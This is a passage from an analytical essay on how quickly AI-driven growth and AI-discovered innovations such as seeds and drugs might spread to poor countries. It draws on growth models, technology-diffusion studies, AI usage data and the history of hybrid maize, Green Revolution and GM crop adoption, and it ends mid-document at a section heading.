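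The claim that AI can quickly take over many tasks now looks much less speculative. According to Amodei's June essay, AI models write most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they struggled to produce a single sensible line. They have also improved at office work and several sciences. Weaknesses that critics point out tend to disappear within months, as happened with AI images of hands with too many fingers. AI can also draft long documents. Language models did most of the drafting of the 2026 forecasting review by Sarma and colleagues, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it. AI could now plausibly write the paperwork for an application to a regulator, though someone would still have to produce the trial data.

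There is also evidence that companies adopt useful AI quickly. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. He said large banks and drug companies were adopting its programming tool much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and some were shortening their normal purchasing procedures. They still needed legal and security approval, so start-ups got new features many months earlier. Clancy had said that rapid adoption across many industries would change his mind, and this evidence partly meets that condition. But Amodei was describing his own company's sales, and sales of an AI tool don't show how fast patients or farmers will adopt discoveries made with it.

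Patel argued that AI ought to spread faster than Amodei expects. An AI system can read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer who likes one copy can hire a thousand more without risking a bad hire. Companies already hire people, which is harder, so if they aren't hiring AI, Patel suspects that it can't yet do the job. If he is right, slow adoption so far is weak evidence of how fast companies would adopt a better system. Patel also mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got less done. The tools in that study are now old, and Amodei estimated in the February interview that AI was speeding up work by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier.

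The evidence has changed much less on whether AI can speed up experiments and regulatory approval, which delay discoveries such as drugs and seeds the most. In June 2026, Amodei still wrote that AI "may soon" replace many of the slow steps in drug testing. He urged regulators to decide now what proof they would accept, so that they don't keep requiring the old tests for years after the new methods work.

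## The view that rich countries will speed ahead while poor ones wait

Amodei expects AI to transform rich economies quickly and fears that poor countries will miss much of the benefit. A third view is that this will happen. People who hold it agree with Besiroglu that AI could bring very fast growth to frontier economies, the countries that develop and first use the most advanced technology. They also agree with Clancy that new technology takes a long time to reach everyone else. On this view, slow global spread would do little to slow growth in the United States or China, but it would leave poor countries much further behind.

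The fullest case for this view is Coefficient Giving's essay on catch-up growth by Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants meant to help poor countries grow faster. He points out that income per person in Britain was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, although the Industrial Revolution eventually benefited Mali too.

His figures also show how the world economy could grow fast even if innovations spread slowly. About 5.4 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries outside China, with an average income of $4,200. They produce some $23 trillion a year, about a fifth of world output. If output in these countries grew by only 2.5 percent while it grew by 18 percent in the rest of the world, world output would still grow by nearly 15 percent in the first year.

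### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

Suppose one country's income follows another's path exactly, ten years later. If the leader grows by 2 percent a year, the follower is about 18 percent poorer. With growth of 18 percent a year, the same delay makes the follower about 81 percent poorer.

Latham-Proença builds this idea into a model of an economy as a long list of tasks. Firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper:

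Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. When machines do half the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 41 percent, because the number of workers doing the other half stays the same. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks, doubling them raises output by 87 percent. When machines do all the tasks, output doubles, and the economy can grow as fast as machines can build more machines.

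This model is closely related to the weak-links model but more favorable to fast growth. Its elasticity of substitution is one, rather than the one half in the earlier examples, so adding machines always raises output somewhat.

The share f follows an S-curve as machines get cheaper and levels off when only the hardest tasks remain. In the central case, this takes 15 years in frontier economies, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. Poor countries go through the same change ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay.

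Poor countries still gain a lot. The equations in Latham-Proença's technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), imply that their average income would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 over the 25 years, compared with about $7,800 without any boost from AI and about $108,000 with no delay.

The 18 percent comes from scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Latham-Proença uses it as a benchmark rather than a forecast. It is slightly below the 20 percent that would count as explosive growth. Frontier economies reach 18 percent only at the end of the 15 years and average about 9 percent over the period.

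The result also depends on machines eventually doing every task people now do. If they take over only half, frontier growth peaks at about 8 percent, and incomes with the delay end up at 57 percent of what they would be without it, instead of a fifth. Latham-Proença calls his central number "too fragile for a literal bet," but he thinks the gap would be large under most assumptions that include fast frontier growth.

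### Where the ten years come from

Low wages are one reason for the delay. In Latham-Proença's example, a robot that does one person's job costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000 would buy the robot, but one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 would not. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans, and their firms may lack reliable electricity, engineers or an existing factory to put the robot in. Finally, AI is better at office work than at physical work, and poor economies depend more on farming and mining.

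The model combines wages, loans and missing inputs in a single number, R. It is the cost of machines relative to labor in the poor country, divided by the same ratio at the frontier. If machine costs halve every h years, the delay D is:

D = h × log2(R)

Suppose machines are ten times less competitive in the poor country, so R is 10, and their costs halve every three years. A tenfold cut takes about 3.32 halvings, so the delay is 3 × 3.32, or about 10 years.

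The formula makes it hard to expect both very fast progress and a long delay. If machine costs halved every year, the same tenfold disadvantage would last only 3.3 years. Latham-Proença acknowledges this tension.

He also has no direct estimate of R. Wages alone would exaggerate it, since a Malawian accountant earns perhaps a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle but also processes fewer accounts. The tenfold disadvantage is what a ten-year delay requires if costs halve every three years, so the formula provides little independent support for the ten years, and the historical evidence is better.

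### Faster arrival, weaker use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The technologies range from spinning spindles to the internet and include tractors, harvesters and fertilizer, but no seeds. Griliches had plotted the share of land under hybrids, but Comin and Mestieri plotted quantities, such as the number of computers or tons of steel, and took each country's income into account. A curve further to the right means that the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means that the country uses it less intensively.

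The average adoption lag, counted from the technology's invention, was 42 years. It was 130 years for spindles, 57 for tractors, 43 for fertilizer and 6 for the internet. Poor countries have almost caught up on this measure. The fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach other countries. For one invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years.

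The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. By the same kind of calculation, non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, but one from 1983 only about 24 percent as intensively. Comin and Mestieri find that these differences in arrival and use can account for three-quarters of the increase in the income gap between the two groups since 1820. Weaker use was responsible for the twentieth-century part of that increase.

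Latham-Proença compares the countries that got recent technologies early with those that got them late. The gap is about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight for cellphones. He adds a few years to account for weak use, which brings his estimate to ten years.

Latham-Proença admits that adding years is a poor way to represent weak use. A country whose use levels off at a quarter of the Western level won't reach the Western level by waiting longer. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that many poor countries never completed the curve for earlier technologies, and that much of the world still lacks electricity. Latham-Proença agrees that his assumption of full catch-up in automation is probably too optimistic. He models poor countries as starting late, but much of the historical problem has been that their use levelled off at a low level.

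This pattern may have changed for digital technology. In a 2026 paper for WIPO, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the study to 31 technologies. They found that developing countries used third-generation mobile networks 98 percent as intensively as advanced economies, and fourth-generation networks 135 percent as intensively. However, the data count everyone living within range of a network, including people who don't own a phone. The fourth-generation estimate is also based on only 32 countries.

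The WIPO paper also raises doubts about the farm estimates. In Comin and Mestieri, the average country used fertilizer 38 percent as intensively as Western countries. In the update, the figure is 95 percent, but only 20 countries gave a usable estimate, compared with 92 before. The figure for tractors rises from 30 to 57 percent. The overall trend toward weaker use is better established than the size of the gap for any one farm technology.

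### Objections from both sides

Some objections Latham-Proença considers would make the gap smaller. AI might shorten the delay by supplying missing expertise, for example by helping a Nigerian company run a chemical plant when it can't find enough chemical engineers. He sees this as a reason for hope but doubts it would outweigh expensive machines and low wages.

Trade could help too, since fast-growing economies would buy more from poor ones. He expects most of the extra demand to be for minerals, energy and tourism. Robots would make manufacturing cheaper in rich countries, so Ethiopia's garment industry would be no more competitive than it is now. Rich countries might also regulate AI more strictly than poor ones, though he thinks competition among the United States, China and Europe makes this unlikely.

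He concedes more to people who doubt that robots will improve quickly. If AI automated only office work, the acceleration would stop early and poor countries could specialize in physical work that the rest of the world still needed, so his argument would matter much less.

According to the technical note, the historical delays are for technologies with ordinary payoffs. If AI made adopters vastly richer, firms and governments would have stronger reasons to adopt it quickly. That would speed adoption where people have had little incentive to adopt, but not where they lack electricity or foreign currency, or where machine makers sell to high-wage countries first.

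### The capacity to absorb technology

Comin and Mestieri measure the gap in use but don't try to explain it. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, attribute it to differences in "absorptive capacity," the ability of a country's firms to take up and build on frontier technology. Better education and management raise this capacity, and barriers to adoption lower it.

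Their model starts from an advantage of being behind, which is that a country can copy instead of inventing. The further behind it is, the more it can copy, and the faster it can improve. If its technology falls too far behind, copying becomes easy enough for it to keep pace. In the long run every country therefore grows as fast as the frontier, but some remain much further behind than others. A country's technology settles at this fraction of the frontier's:

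q = (θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g)))^(1/ε)

Here θ is absorptive capacity, β is the chance that a firm keeps its profits instead of losing them to corruption or seizure, π is the profit from a new technology, and Γ is the cost of adopting it. In addition, ρ is how much people prefer income now to income later, g is the frontier's growth rate, and ε is how much easier copying becomes as the gap widens.

Acemoglu and colleagues' formula implies that faster frontier growth would leave followers further behind even if nothing about them changed, though they don't use it to study an AI boom. With the values they chose for a diagram, a ρ of 0.01 and an ε of 1.1, raising g from 2 to 18 percent cuts q to about a fifth of its previous level, so a country at half the frontier's level would end up at about a tenth. With an ε of 2, q would fall only to about two-fifths. The values are illustrative and the match with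 Latham-Proença's fifth is a coincidence, but both models predict a wider gap.

The two models differ on what poor countries can do about lagging behind. In Latham-Proença's central case, the delay is fixed and the gap stops widening once everyone has automated. In the other model, a country that improves its schools, courts or banks grows faster than the frontier for a while and settles closer to it. In a harsher version, countries that start too far behind can't absorb much technology and may keep falling further behind.

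Acemoglu and colleagues also allow for frontier technology that suits poor countries badly, as when breeders develop seeds to resist pests that are common only in their own country. They warn that AI could widen income gaps in the same way if companies design it for rich economies. Most of their evidence for the model is correlations, such as the one between university education and productivity, which fit their explanation but don't prove it.

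### Who uses AI now

People in rich countries are much more likely to use AI tools than people in poor ones. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 63 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in Singapore used generative AI in early 2026. An earlier report by Microsoft (2026) put the share at 24.7 percent in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South for the second half of 2025. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, but the ratio had barely changed, with the North's share about 1.75 times the South's in both periods.

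*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own systems, adjusted for how many people own computers and how much they use phones instead. The estimates are therefore least reliable for countries where most people go online by phone. According to Latham-Proença, an IMF study of Windows devices also finds that poor countries use language models less, but that study presumably has a similar weakness.

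The gap is much larger in how often people use AI. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often in May 2025 as those in low-income countries. The comparison leaves out people with no internet connection, so it understates the difference between whole populations. This gap resembles the historical pattern in Comin and Mestieri, with a technology that arrives almost everywhere at once but gets little use in poor countries.

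Anthropic's data on the use of its Claude models also support this view. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. More than half of India's use was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that AI has reached fewer kinds of work in India.

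Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tends to use Claude 0.7 percent more, so one ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. But *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reexamines the company's data and finds that income doesn't predict use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

A later report from Anthropic (2026) found that use was evening out across American states and would equalize within two to five years if the trend continued. It found no such trend between countries, though Todor's summary of the report notes that high-use countries were not pulling away either. This suggests a stable gap, but a few months of data from one company can't show whether it will last.

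Language is another obstacle, including for AI advisers that could help farmers choose seeds. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They found only ten for Nigerian Pidgin, which has about 85 million speakers. Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. These counts reflect where developers have put their effort but don't measure how well the models work.

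### Why discoveries might reach poor countries sooner

All of these data concern AI tools. They help predict which farmers will get advice from AI and which companies will automate their offices, but they are weak evidence about who will benefit from AI-discovered innovations.

Some of Latham-Proença's reasons for delay also apply less to discoveries than to robots. Low wages make a robot a bad investment, but they don't make a malaria vaccine or a higher-yielding seed less useful. A crop that survives weedkiller is a partial exception, because it saves the cost of weeding by hand. Seeds and pills also require much less borrowing than robots do. But a seed may need water and fertilizer, and a drug may need a clinic. Both also need government approval, which the formula for D doesn't include.

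This difference could change what happens after the 25 years. Latham-Proença describes a future in which poor countries catch up with rich ones, but he doubts it will happen by default. It would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, and he expects most of AI's gains in this period to come from expensive machines. An unpatented seed or a free software fix is much closer to such an idea than a robot is. If discoveries like these provide a large part of AI's benefits, poor countries could do better than his model predicts. The unpatented high-yielding varieties of the Green Revolution had the same advantage, so their spread is a good test of how much it helps.

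## How long improved varieties took to spread

The unpatented high-yielding varieties spread far more widely in Asia than in Africa. By 2000, they covered 95 percent of the wheat land in South Asia, but in the late 1990s improved varieties of any kind covered only about a fifth of the food-crop land in sub-Saharan Africa. Hybrid maize and GM crops, which companies sold for profit, spread just as unevenly, so "slow" doesn't describe any of these crops well.

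### Hybrid maize

Hybrid corn in Iowa is the standard example of fast spread. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, the sociologists Ryan and Gross found that all but two of the 259 farmers they studied had planted hybrids within about 13 years. Some had started ten years or more before others, and Ryan and Gross thought this gap needed explaining as much as the overall speed did. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, adoption across the state was complete by 1942, about 13 years after the seed went on sale.

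Hybrids took 4.3 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of Iowa's maize area, according to Griliches's formula. The same curve takes 2 × ln(99)/1.02, or about nine years, to rise from 1 to 99 percent. In the few years before that, a handful of farmers tried early hybrids that seed companies soon replaced. Hybrids reached 10 percent of Iowa's maize area 18 years after Jones solved the problem of seed production in 1918, and 90 percent after 22 years.

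All of these figures are correct, but they measure different periods. A forecast that starts when an AI system identifies a promising drug should use a count like the 22-year one, while a forecast that starts when pharmacies already stock the drug should use one like the four-year count.

Griliches's dissertation contains the estimates needed for the same calculation in other states. Iowa was the fastest of his 31 states and Tennessee the slowest.

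| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | Years from 10 to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling, as a share of maize area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 8.6 | 80% |

The time varied even more between districts, from about three years in one part of Minnesota to about 15 in parts of Tennessee and Virginia.

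Alabama started 12 years after Iowa and took about four years longer than Iowa to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. The late start therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between when the two states reached 90 percent. Tennessee started five years before Alabama, but the two reached 90 percent of their ceilings within a year of each other.

Farmers soon began planting good seed. Griliches used official yield trials to find the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old maize in each area. On average, hybrids reached his 10 percent mark about two years later.

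Seed companies were looking for profit, so they tended to go first to places where maize covered more of the farmland. The rank correlation between maize's share of farmland and how early they arrived was 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where experiment stations had done little early breeding and private seed companies faced obstacles. Profit also influenced how fast farmers switched to hybrids. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more grain where yields were already high. A 15 percent gain adds 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but three bushels on an acre that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of maize also gained more in total.

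Griliches also tried to explain the speed of adoption by farmers' standard of living, without success. He admitted that poor farmers and poor maize land usually went together in the United States, so their effects are hard to separate. His best evidence came from the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but yields were low and unreliable. Hybrids spread slowly there too, and in western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota they leveled off at 30 to 60 percent of the maize area. Adoption could therefore stop well short of full coverage even in a rich country with good roads and plenty of seed.

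The economic historian Richard Sutch disputes part of this account in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. He argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936 and that the earliest farmers adopted them because of a sustained government publicity campaign. Henry A. Wallace directed the campaign as Secretary of Agriculture while he still had a financial interest in his seed company, Pioneer. Sutch argues that later farmers switched because of the droughts of the 1930s. If he is right, even the best-known case of rapid adoption depended on a powerful promoter and repeated drought. His argument is mainly about how adoption began in the Corn Belt, so it is a weaker challenge to Griliches's explanation of why Alabama and Tennessee adopted hybrids later.

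### Wheat and rice in Asia and Africa

In at least some places, Asian farmers adopted the high-yielding varieties about as quickly as Iowans had adopted hybrids. Paarlberg and colleagues cite a study of thirty rice-growing villages between 1966 and 1972, where more than 90 percent of both large and small farms adopted the new rice within a decade of its arrival. The small farms adopted it sooner, and could plant and harvest it with the hand tools they already had.

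The spread looks slower across whole regions. The new rice grew on none of South Asia's rice area in 1965 and on 71 percent of it in 2000. In East and Southeast Asia, the new rice covered more than 80 percent of the rice area by 2000, and the new wheat covered nearly 90 percent of the wheat area.

The village and regional figures differ partly because the village figures count farmers, while the regional figure counts land. A farmer who tries the new rice in one field counts as an adopter, even if the rest of the farm is unconverted. The thirty villages may also have had better water than most. The regional figure could therefore combine well-watered areas that converted within a decade with dry or flooded areas that hardly converted at all, or it could reflect gradual conversion in every district over 35 years. The 71 percent figure is consistent with both explanations, though the village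 results make the first more plausible.

Improved varieties covered about 22 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's food-crop area in the late 1990s, by a common estimate. Many African farmers lacked water and fertilizer, and depended on crops other than wheat and rice. The early Green Revolution offered them little until breeders improved those crops. Much of Africa's delay may therefore resemble Alabama's, in that farmers had to wait for a suitable seed before they could decide whether to plant it.

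More recent data show that the spread continued. Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria estimated how widely farmers in developing countries used crop technologies from CGIAR, an international network of public research centers, between 1961 and 2020. CGIAR reports that they found these technologies covered at least 221 million hectares by 2020 and brought gains worth $47 billion a year. CIMMYT, the network's maize and wheat center, puts sub-Saharan Africa's share at 30 percent, or about 66 million hectares if that is a share of the land.

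WIPO cites another estimate that modern varieties raised African farm productivity by 47 percent between 1980 and 2010, though it also finds that Africa still lags well behind other regions in adopting them. African farmers thus eventually gained more than the early figures suggested, but decades later than farmers in Asia.

Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimate that high-yielding varieties raised yields in the developing world by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They calculate that average income there would have been 17 percent lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come ten years later. This suggests that places where adoption started late lost a lot of income, even if the varieties then took only a decade to spread in good conditions.

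### GM crops where farmers could plant them

GM seed spread at a similar pace in countries that allowed it. Paarlberg and colleagues report that GM varieties covered three-quarters of the soybean area in the United States seven years after they went on sale. The United States developed the technology, but according to WIPO, other countries took less time to plant 80 percent of a crop's land with GM seed. South Africa was faster in cotton, Argentina in soybeans and Brazil in maize.

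WIPO suggests several reasons why GM crops spread faster in some places than in others. Argentine farmers benefited from local prices, available inputs and supportive institutions, while South Africa had a simple approval process. In the United States, worried consumers and cautious regulators slowed the spread of GM crops meant for food. Experience also helped in India, where farmers who already grew hybrid cotton adopted GM cotton faster than others. In Brazil, farmers planted smuggled seeds before approval, so counting from approval can make the spread there look faster than it was.

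Farmers can start growing a GM crop well before or after its official approval. *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) therefore also records the first year when farmers in each country could harvest a GM crop without government interference. Pakistan approved GM cotton in 2010, but farmers there had grown it since about 2003 with seeds from India. Australia's federal government approved GM rapeseed in 2003, but every state banned it until 2007.

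These dates distinguish countries that started late from those that adopted slowly. Americans harvested GM maize without restriction from 1996 and Brazilians only from 2009, yet Brazil then took less time to reach 80 percent. Brazilian farmers and seed companies could learn from 13 years of American harvests. Starting dates for cotton vary even more. China, Australia and Mexico began one year after the United States, India six years after, Brazil 11, Sudan 16, and Ethiopia and Malawi 24.

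Most countries never started growing GM crops. Others, such as Spain, stopped at a low level. European rules keep GM maize below a third of Spain's maize crop. Honduras allows GM maize in parts of only three of its 18 departments. Burkina Faso began growing GM cotton in 2008 and withdrew its approval in 2016. An S-curve can't represent that reversal because it only rises. Scientists also developed GM wheat and rice in the 1990s, but according to Paarlberg and colleagues, nobody released them for sale to farmers at the time.

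Hansen and Wingender compared countries that approved GM crops with those that didn't on 13 characteristics from before or around the time the seeds arrived, including income, climate, soil and the importance of farming. They found no statistically significant difference on any of them. With so few countries, the comparison could miss moderate differences, but it is still good evidence that government permission, rather than wealth or climate, separated the two groups.

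Patents evidently didn't prevent rapid adoption where the seed was legal and profitable. Monsanto's patented GM soybeans took over American fields about as fast as the Green Revolution's unpatented rice took over the thirty Asian villages. Free seed may well have helped poor farmers, but it didn't produce rapid adoption in Africa.

Farmers can be much slower to adopt technologies other than seed. WIPO reports that American farmers began using precision agriculture, which combines sensors, satellite navigation and data analysis, in the 1980s. Fewer than a third of them use any of it today. The equipment is expensive, and farmers usually buy it one piece at a time. Some farmers in other countries have given it up because it didn't pay. American farmers, often on the same farms, adopted GM soybeans within a decade, so conservatism alone can't explain why they adopted the equipment slowly. AI-discovered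 pills may likewise spread faster than AI-discovered materials that need new factories.

### Replacing old improved varieties

Once nearly all farmers grow some improved variety, adoption figures no longer show how up to date their seed is. Kramer and Spielman's *Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties* describes how researchers moved from studying the first switch away from traditional crops to studying variety replacement, the often slow switch from older improved varieties to newer ones. Replacement matters because newer varieties can restore resistance to pests and diseases as well as raise yields.

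A common way to measure replacement is the average age of the varieties in farmers' fields:

average age = sum of (share of area × years since release)

If half the land has a variety released 20 years ago and the other half has one released four years ago, the average age is 12 years. If farmers keep planting the same two varieties, the average rises by one year every year, while the adoption rate stays at 100 percent.

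Indian farmers adopted the first high-yielding varieties quickly but have been slow to replace some of their successors. Farmers in the east still grow Swarna, a rice variety released around 1980, and some in central and western areas still grow Lok-1, a wheat variety from the early 1980s.

Krishna, Lantican and colleagues count 1,345 new maize varieties released in 18 African countries between 1995 and 2015, or about 75 per country. Around 60 percent had known CGIAR parentage. By 2015, CGIAR-related varieties from those two decades covered 34 percent of the maize area, or 9.5 million hectares. The share for all new varieties must be higher, since this figure excludes those without CGIAR parents. Even so, after two decades of releases, farmers still planted older or traditional maize on a large part of the land.

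Multiplying the seed of a newly released variety takes land, irrigation, money and a good guess about how much farmers will buy. Kramer and Spielman point out that this work has received little investment compared with breeding. Many small farmers also get their seed from other farmers rather than from companies, so a newly released variety may not reach them for years.

Replacement went much faster in the early years of hybrid maize in Iowa. Griliches reports that the number of seed companies entering hybrids in one district's official yield trials rose from five in 1935 to 50 in 1941. Iowa farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year, so each company had a yearly chance to persuade them to switch. Farmers who save their own wheat or rice seed have less reason to visit a seller.

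But the need to buy seed every year can't be the whole explanation. CIMMYT reports that most wheat farmers using CGIAR-related varieties had reached a second or third generation of modern varieties, compared with about 10 percent of maize farmers. This may be because modern wheat arrived earlier in many places, leaving more time for successors. The number of generations is also a poor guide to a variety's age, since a third-generation wheat may be decades old.

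When breeding speeds up, farmers who are slow to replace their varieties miss out on more yield. If breeders raise potential yields by 1 percent a year, a farmer growing a 20-year-old variety harvests 18 percent less than the newest one would produce. If AI helped breeders raise yields by 3 percent a year, the gap would be 45 percent. The farmer would be no worse off than before, but much of the benefit of faster breeding would go unused.

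None of these crop researchers discusses AI, but a similar problem could arise with AI discoveries. An AI system that designs a better battery material every year may do little for a factory that changes its equipment once a decade. Software users already have this problem when they install one security fix and skip later ones.

### Errors in what farmers report

Many adoption figures depend on farmers knowing which variety they grow. Scientists can now check farmers' answers by comparing DNA from a leaf or some grain in the field with DNA from known varieties. Frédéric Kosmowski and colleagues did this with sweet potatoes in southern Ethiopia and found that about 20 percent of farmers thought a local variety was improved, while about 19 percent thought an improved variety was local.

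Mistakes like these can nearly cancel out in the overall adoption rate. Suppose 40 of 100 farmers grow an improved variety, but ten of them think it is traditional, while ten of the other 60 think their traditional variety is improved. A survey would still count 40 adopters, the correct number, but a quarter of them would be growing a traditional variety. A researcher who compared the reported adopters' harvests with everyone else's would underestimate how much the improved variety raised yields.

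Farmers' mistakes about which varieties they grow probably affect some of these records more than others. Iowans bought hybrid seed from a salesman every year and had little reason to be confused. The new wheat and rice were visibly shorter than the old. GM crops are easy to check because, as Paarlberg and colleagues note, a strip that detects their proteins cost only $4 to $6 around 2001. Farmers who save seed or get it from a neighbor, as many in Africa do, are more likely to be wrong. The replacement of older improved varieties by newer ones is hardest to measure by asking farmers, because they may know that their maize is improved without knowing its name or when it came out.

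These errors make small differences between African countries or years unreliable. But they are much too small to explain why improved wheat reached 95 percent adoption in South Asia, or why GM varieties cover most soybean land in one country and none in another.

### Why an average speed misleads

Suppose a new seed reaches nearly every farmer in half of a country within ten years and nobody in the other half. The national share rises to about 50 percent, an average of five percentage points a year. It would then stay there until something changed in the other half, such as a new law, a canal or a variety bred for drier soil. A forecaster who extended the first decade's trend would wrongly predict that everyone would have the seed after 20 years.

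An average can also make users look more reluctant than they are. The farmers in the thirty villages were far from cautious, yet South Asia's 71 percent after 35 years works out to about two percentage points a year, which makes its rice farmers look very cautious. Griliches noted the underlying mathematical problem in his dissertation. Adding up several S-curves doesn't usually produce another S-curve of the same kind, and the total follows one closely only if the places in it develop in similar ways. His method worked for American states because they were similar enough, but the world's countries differ too much in their laws, climates and staple crops.

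The seed record is a problem for both Clancy's and Latham-Proença's predictions. Clancy expects many small obstacles to slow new technology. The record does contain long delays, but most of them came before farmers could buy a suitable seed, and adoption afterward often took ten years or less. In Latham-Proença's model, poor countries wait a fixed ten years and then catch up fully. Among the countries that grew GM cotton, the delay ranged from one year to 24, and most countries never grew it.

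A better forecast for an AI-discovered innovation would start by dividing its potential users into two groups. The first could buy a version that works for them as soon as it went on sale, and the history of improved seeds suggests that most of them would adopt it within about a decade if it were clearly profitable. The second would have to wait for a redesign, an approval or a missing input, and their delay would depend on how long that took. The forecast therefore depends more on the size of each group, and on whether AI can move people from the second group to the first, than on a typical speed of adoption.

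## How much of the time before release AI can remove

Most of the long delays in the seed record came before farmers could buy a suitable seed, so AI would help most by shortening that wait. The most detailed figures on the wait are for GM crops. A 2022 survey by the research firm AgbioInvestor found an average of 16.5 years from discovery to authorization. Four of the largest developers (BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta) supplied the data, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). The survey covered only major-crop traits approved for planting in two countries and for import in at least five.

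AgbioInvestor produced the survey for CropLife International, the companies' trade association, and the summary in AgroPages cites it in calling for more uniform rules worldwide. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to report long regulatory delays. But *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) cites a separate study that also found growing delays. In the United States, GM crops whose developers applied later spent 1,146 days longer in the regulatory pipeline than those whose developers applied before 1997.

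### Seven overlapping stages

Beghin and colleagues give the survey's cost and length for each stage, with the lengths converted here from months to years:

| Stage | Main work | Cost, $ million | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | Finding promising genes | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Late discovery | Testing the best of them in plants | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Construct optimization | Refining the DNA to insert | 13.4 | 2.4 |
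| Event production and selection | Inserting it and choosing the best plant | 21.8 | 2.9 |
| Breeding and wide-area testing | Moving the trait into farmers' varieties and running field trials | 29.0 | 6.6 |
| Regulatory science | Safety studies | 32.9 | 9.4 |
| Registration | Applications and regulators' reviews | 10.3 | 7.7 |

Discovery costs $7.6 million, the three development stages from construct optimization to field trials cost $64.2 million, and approval costs $43.2 million, for a total of $115 million. WIPO describes the $64.2 million as covering everything from discovery to commercialization, but then the total would be only $107.4 million and approval would be 40 percent of it, not the 37.6 percent WIPO reports. WIPO also describes the $43.2 million as the cost per country, but that amount covers approvals in several countries.

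The years spent on each stage add up to about 33, twice the actual 16.5, because companies work on several stages at once. For instance, they start safety studies while researchers are still working on discovery. AgroPages reports that the regulatory phase takes 51.1 percent of the time. *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing* makes clear that this is a share of the 33 years, so it doesn't mean that regulation adds eight years to the wait.

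### What remains if AI does the discovery

Suppose AI could do all the discovery work instantly. The two discovery stages take 4.4 years, so at most this would leave:

16.5 − 4.4 = 12.1 years

Development would be about 1.4 times as fast. Now suppose AI also halved the time for breeding and field trials, saving another 3.3 years:

12.1 − 3.3 = 8.8 years

To reach 8.8 years, companies would also have to shorten the safety studies, which alone take 9.4 years. Beghin and colleagues estimate that the two regulatory stages together span about 12.5 years, allowing for their overlap. If nothing shortened that period, removing discovery would leave a wait of 12 to 13 years, and halving the breeding time wouldn't shorten it further. The actual wait may fall between 8.8 years and this longer figure. Companies have little reason to hurry a safety study if the seed won't be ready for years, so some of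 these studies might finish sooner if breeding did.

Even if discovery were free, companies couldn't develop many more traits either. Discovery is only 7 percent of the cost, so the same budget would pay for about 7 percent more traits. AI might save more money by choosing genes that are less likely to fail in the expensive later stages.

Lighter regulation would save more time than instant discovery would. Beghin and colleagues consider a genome-edited crop that regulators treat like a conventional one. They assume that each of the two regulatory stages would take a year and that more precise editing would halve the time for breeding and trials. On these assumptions, the crop would be ready in about 10 years, compared with 15 for a GM crop in their version of the timeline.

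They also use a survey of experts, whose estimates are much shorter. On average, the experts expected an edited crop to take five years under conventional rules and 11 under GM rules. Research and discovery accounted for a year and a half of either total, so removing that stage would save a quarter as much time as switching from GM to conventional rules. But the experts disagreed widely. Their estimates of the time needed for GM approval averaged five years, with a standard deviation of three.

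Delay also affects which crops companies try to develop. Beghin and colleagues calculate that an edited crop would need about two and a half times as much annual revenue to break even under GM rules. A company might therefore never release an edit that helps only a small group of farmers, even if AI had found it cheaply.

### Discovery has already become cheaper

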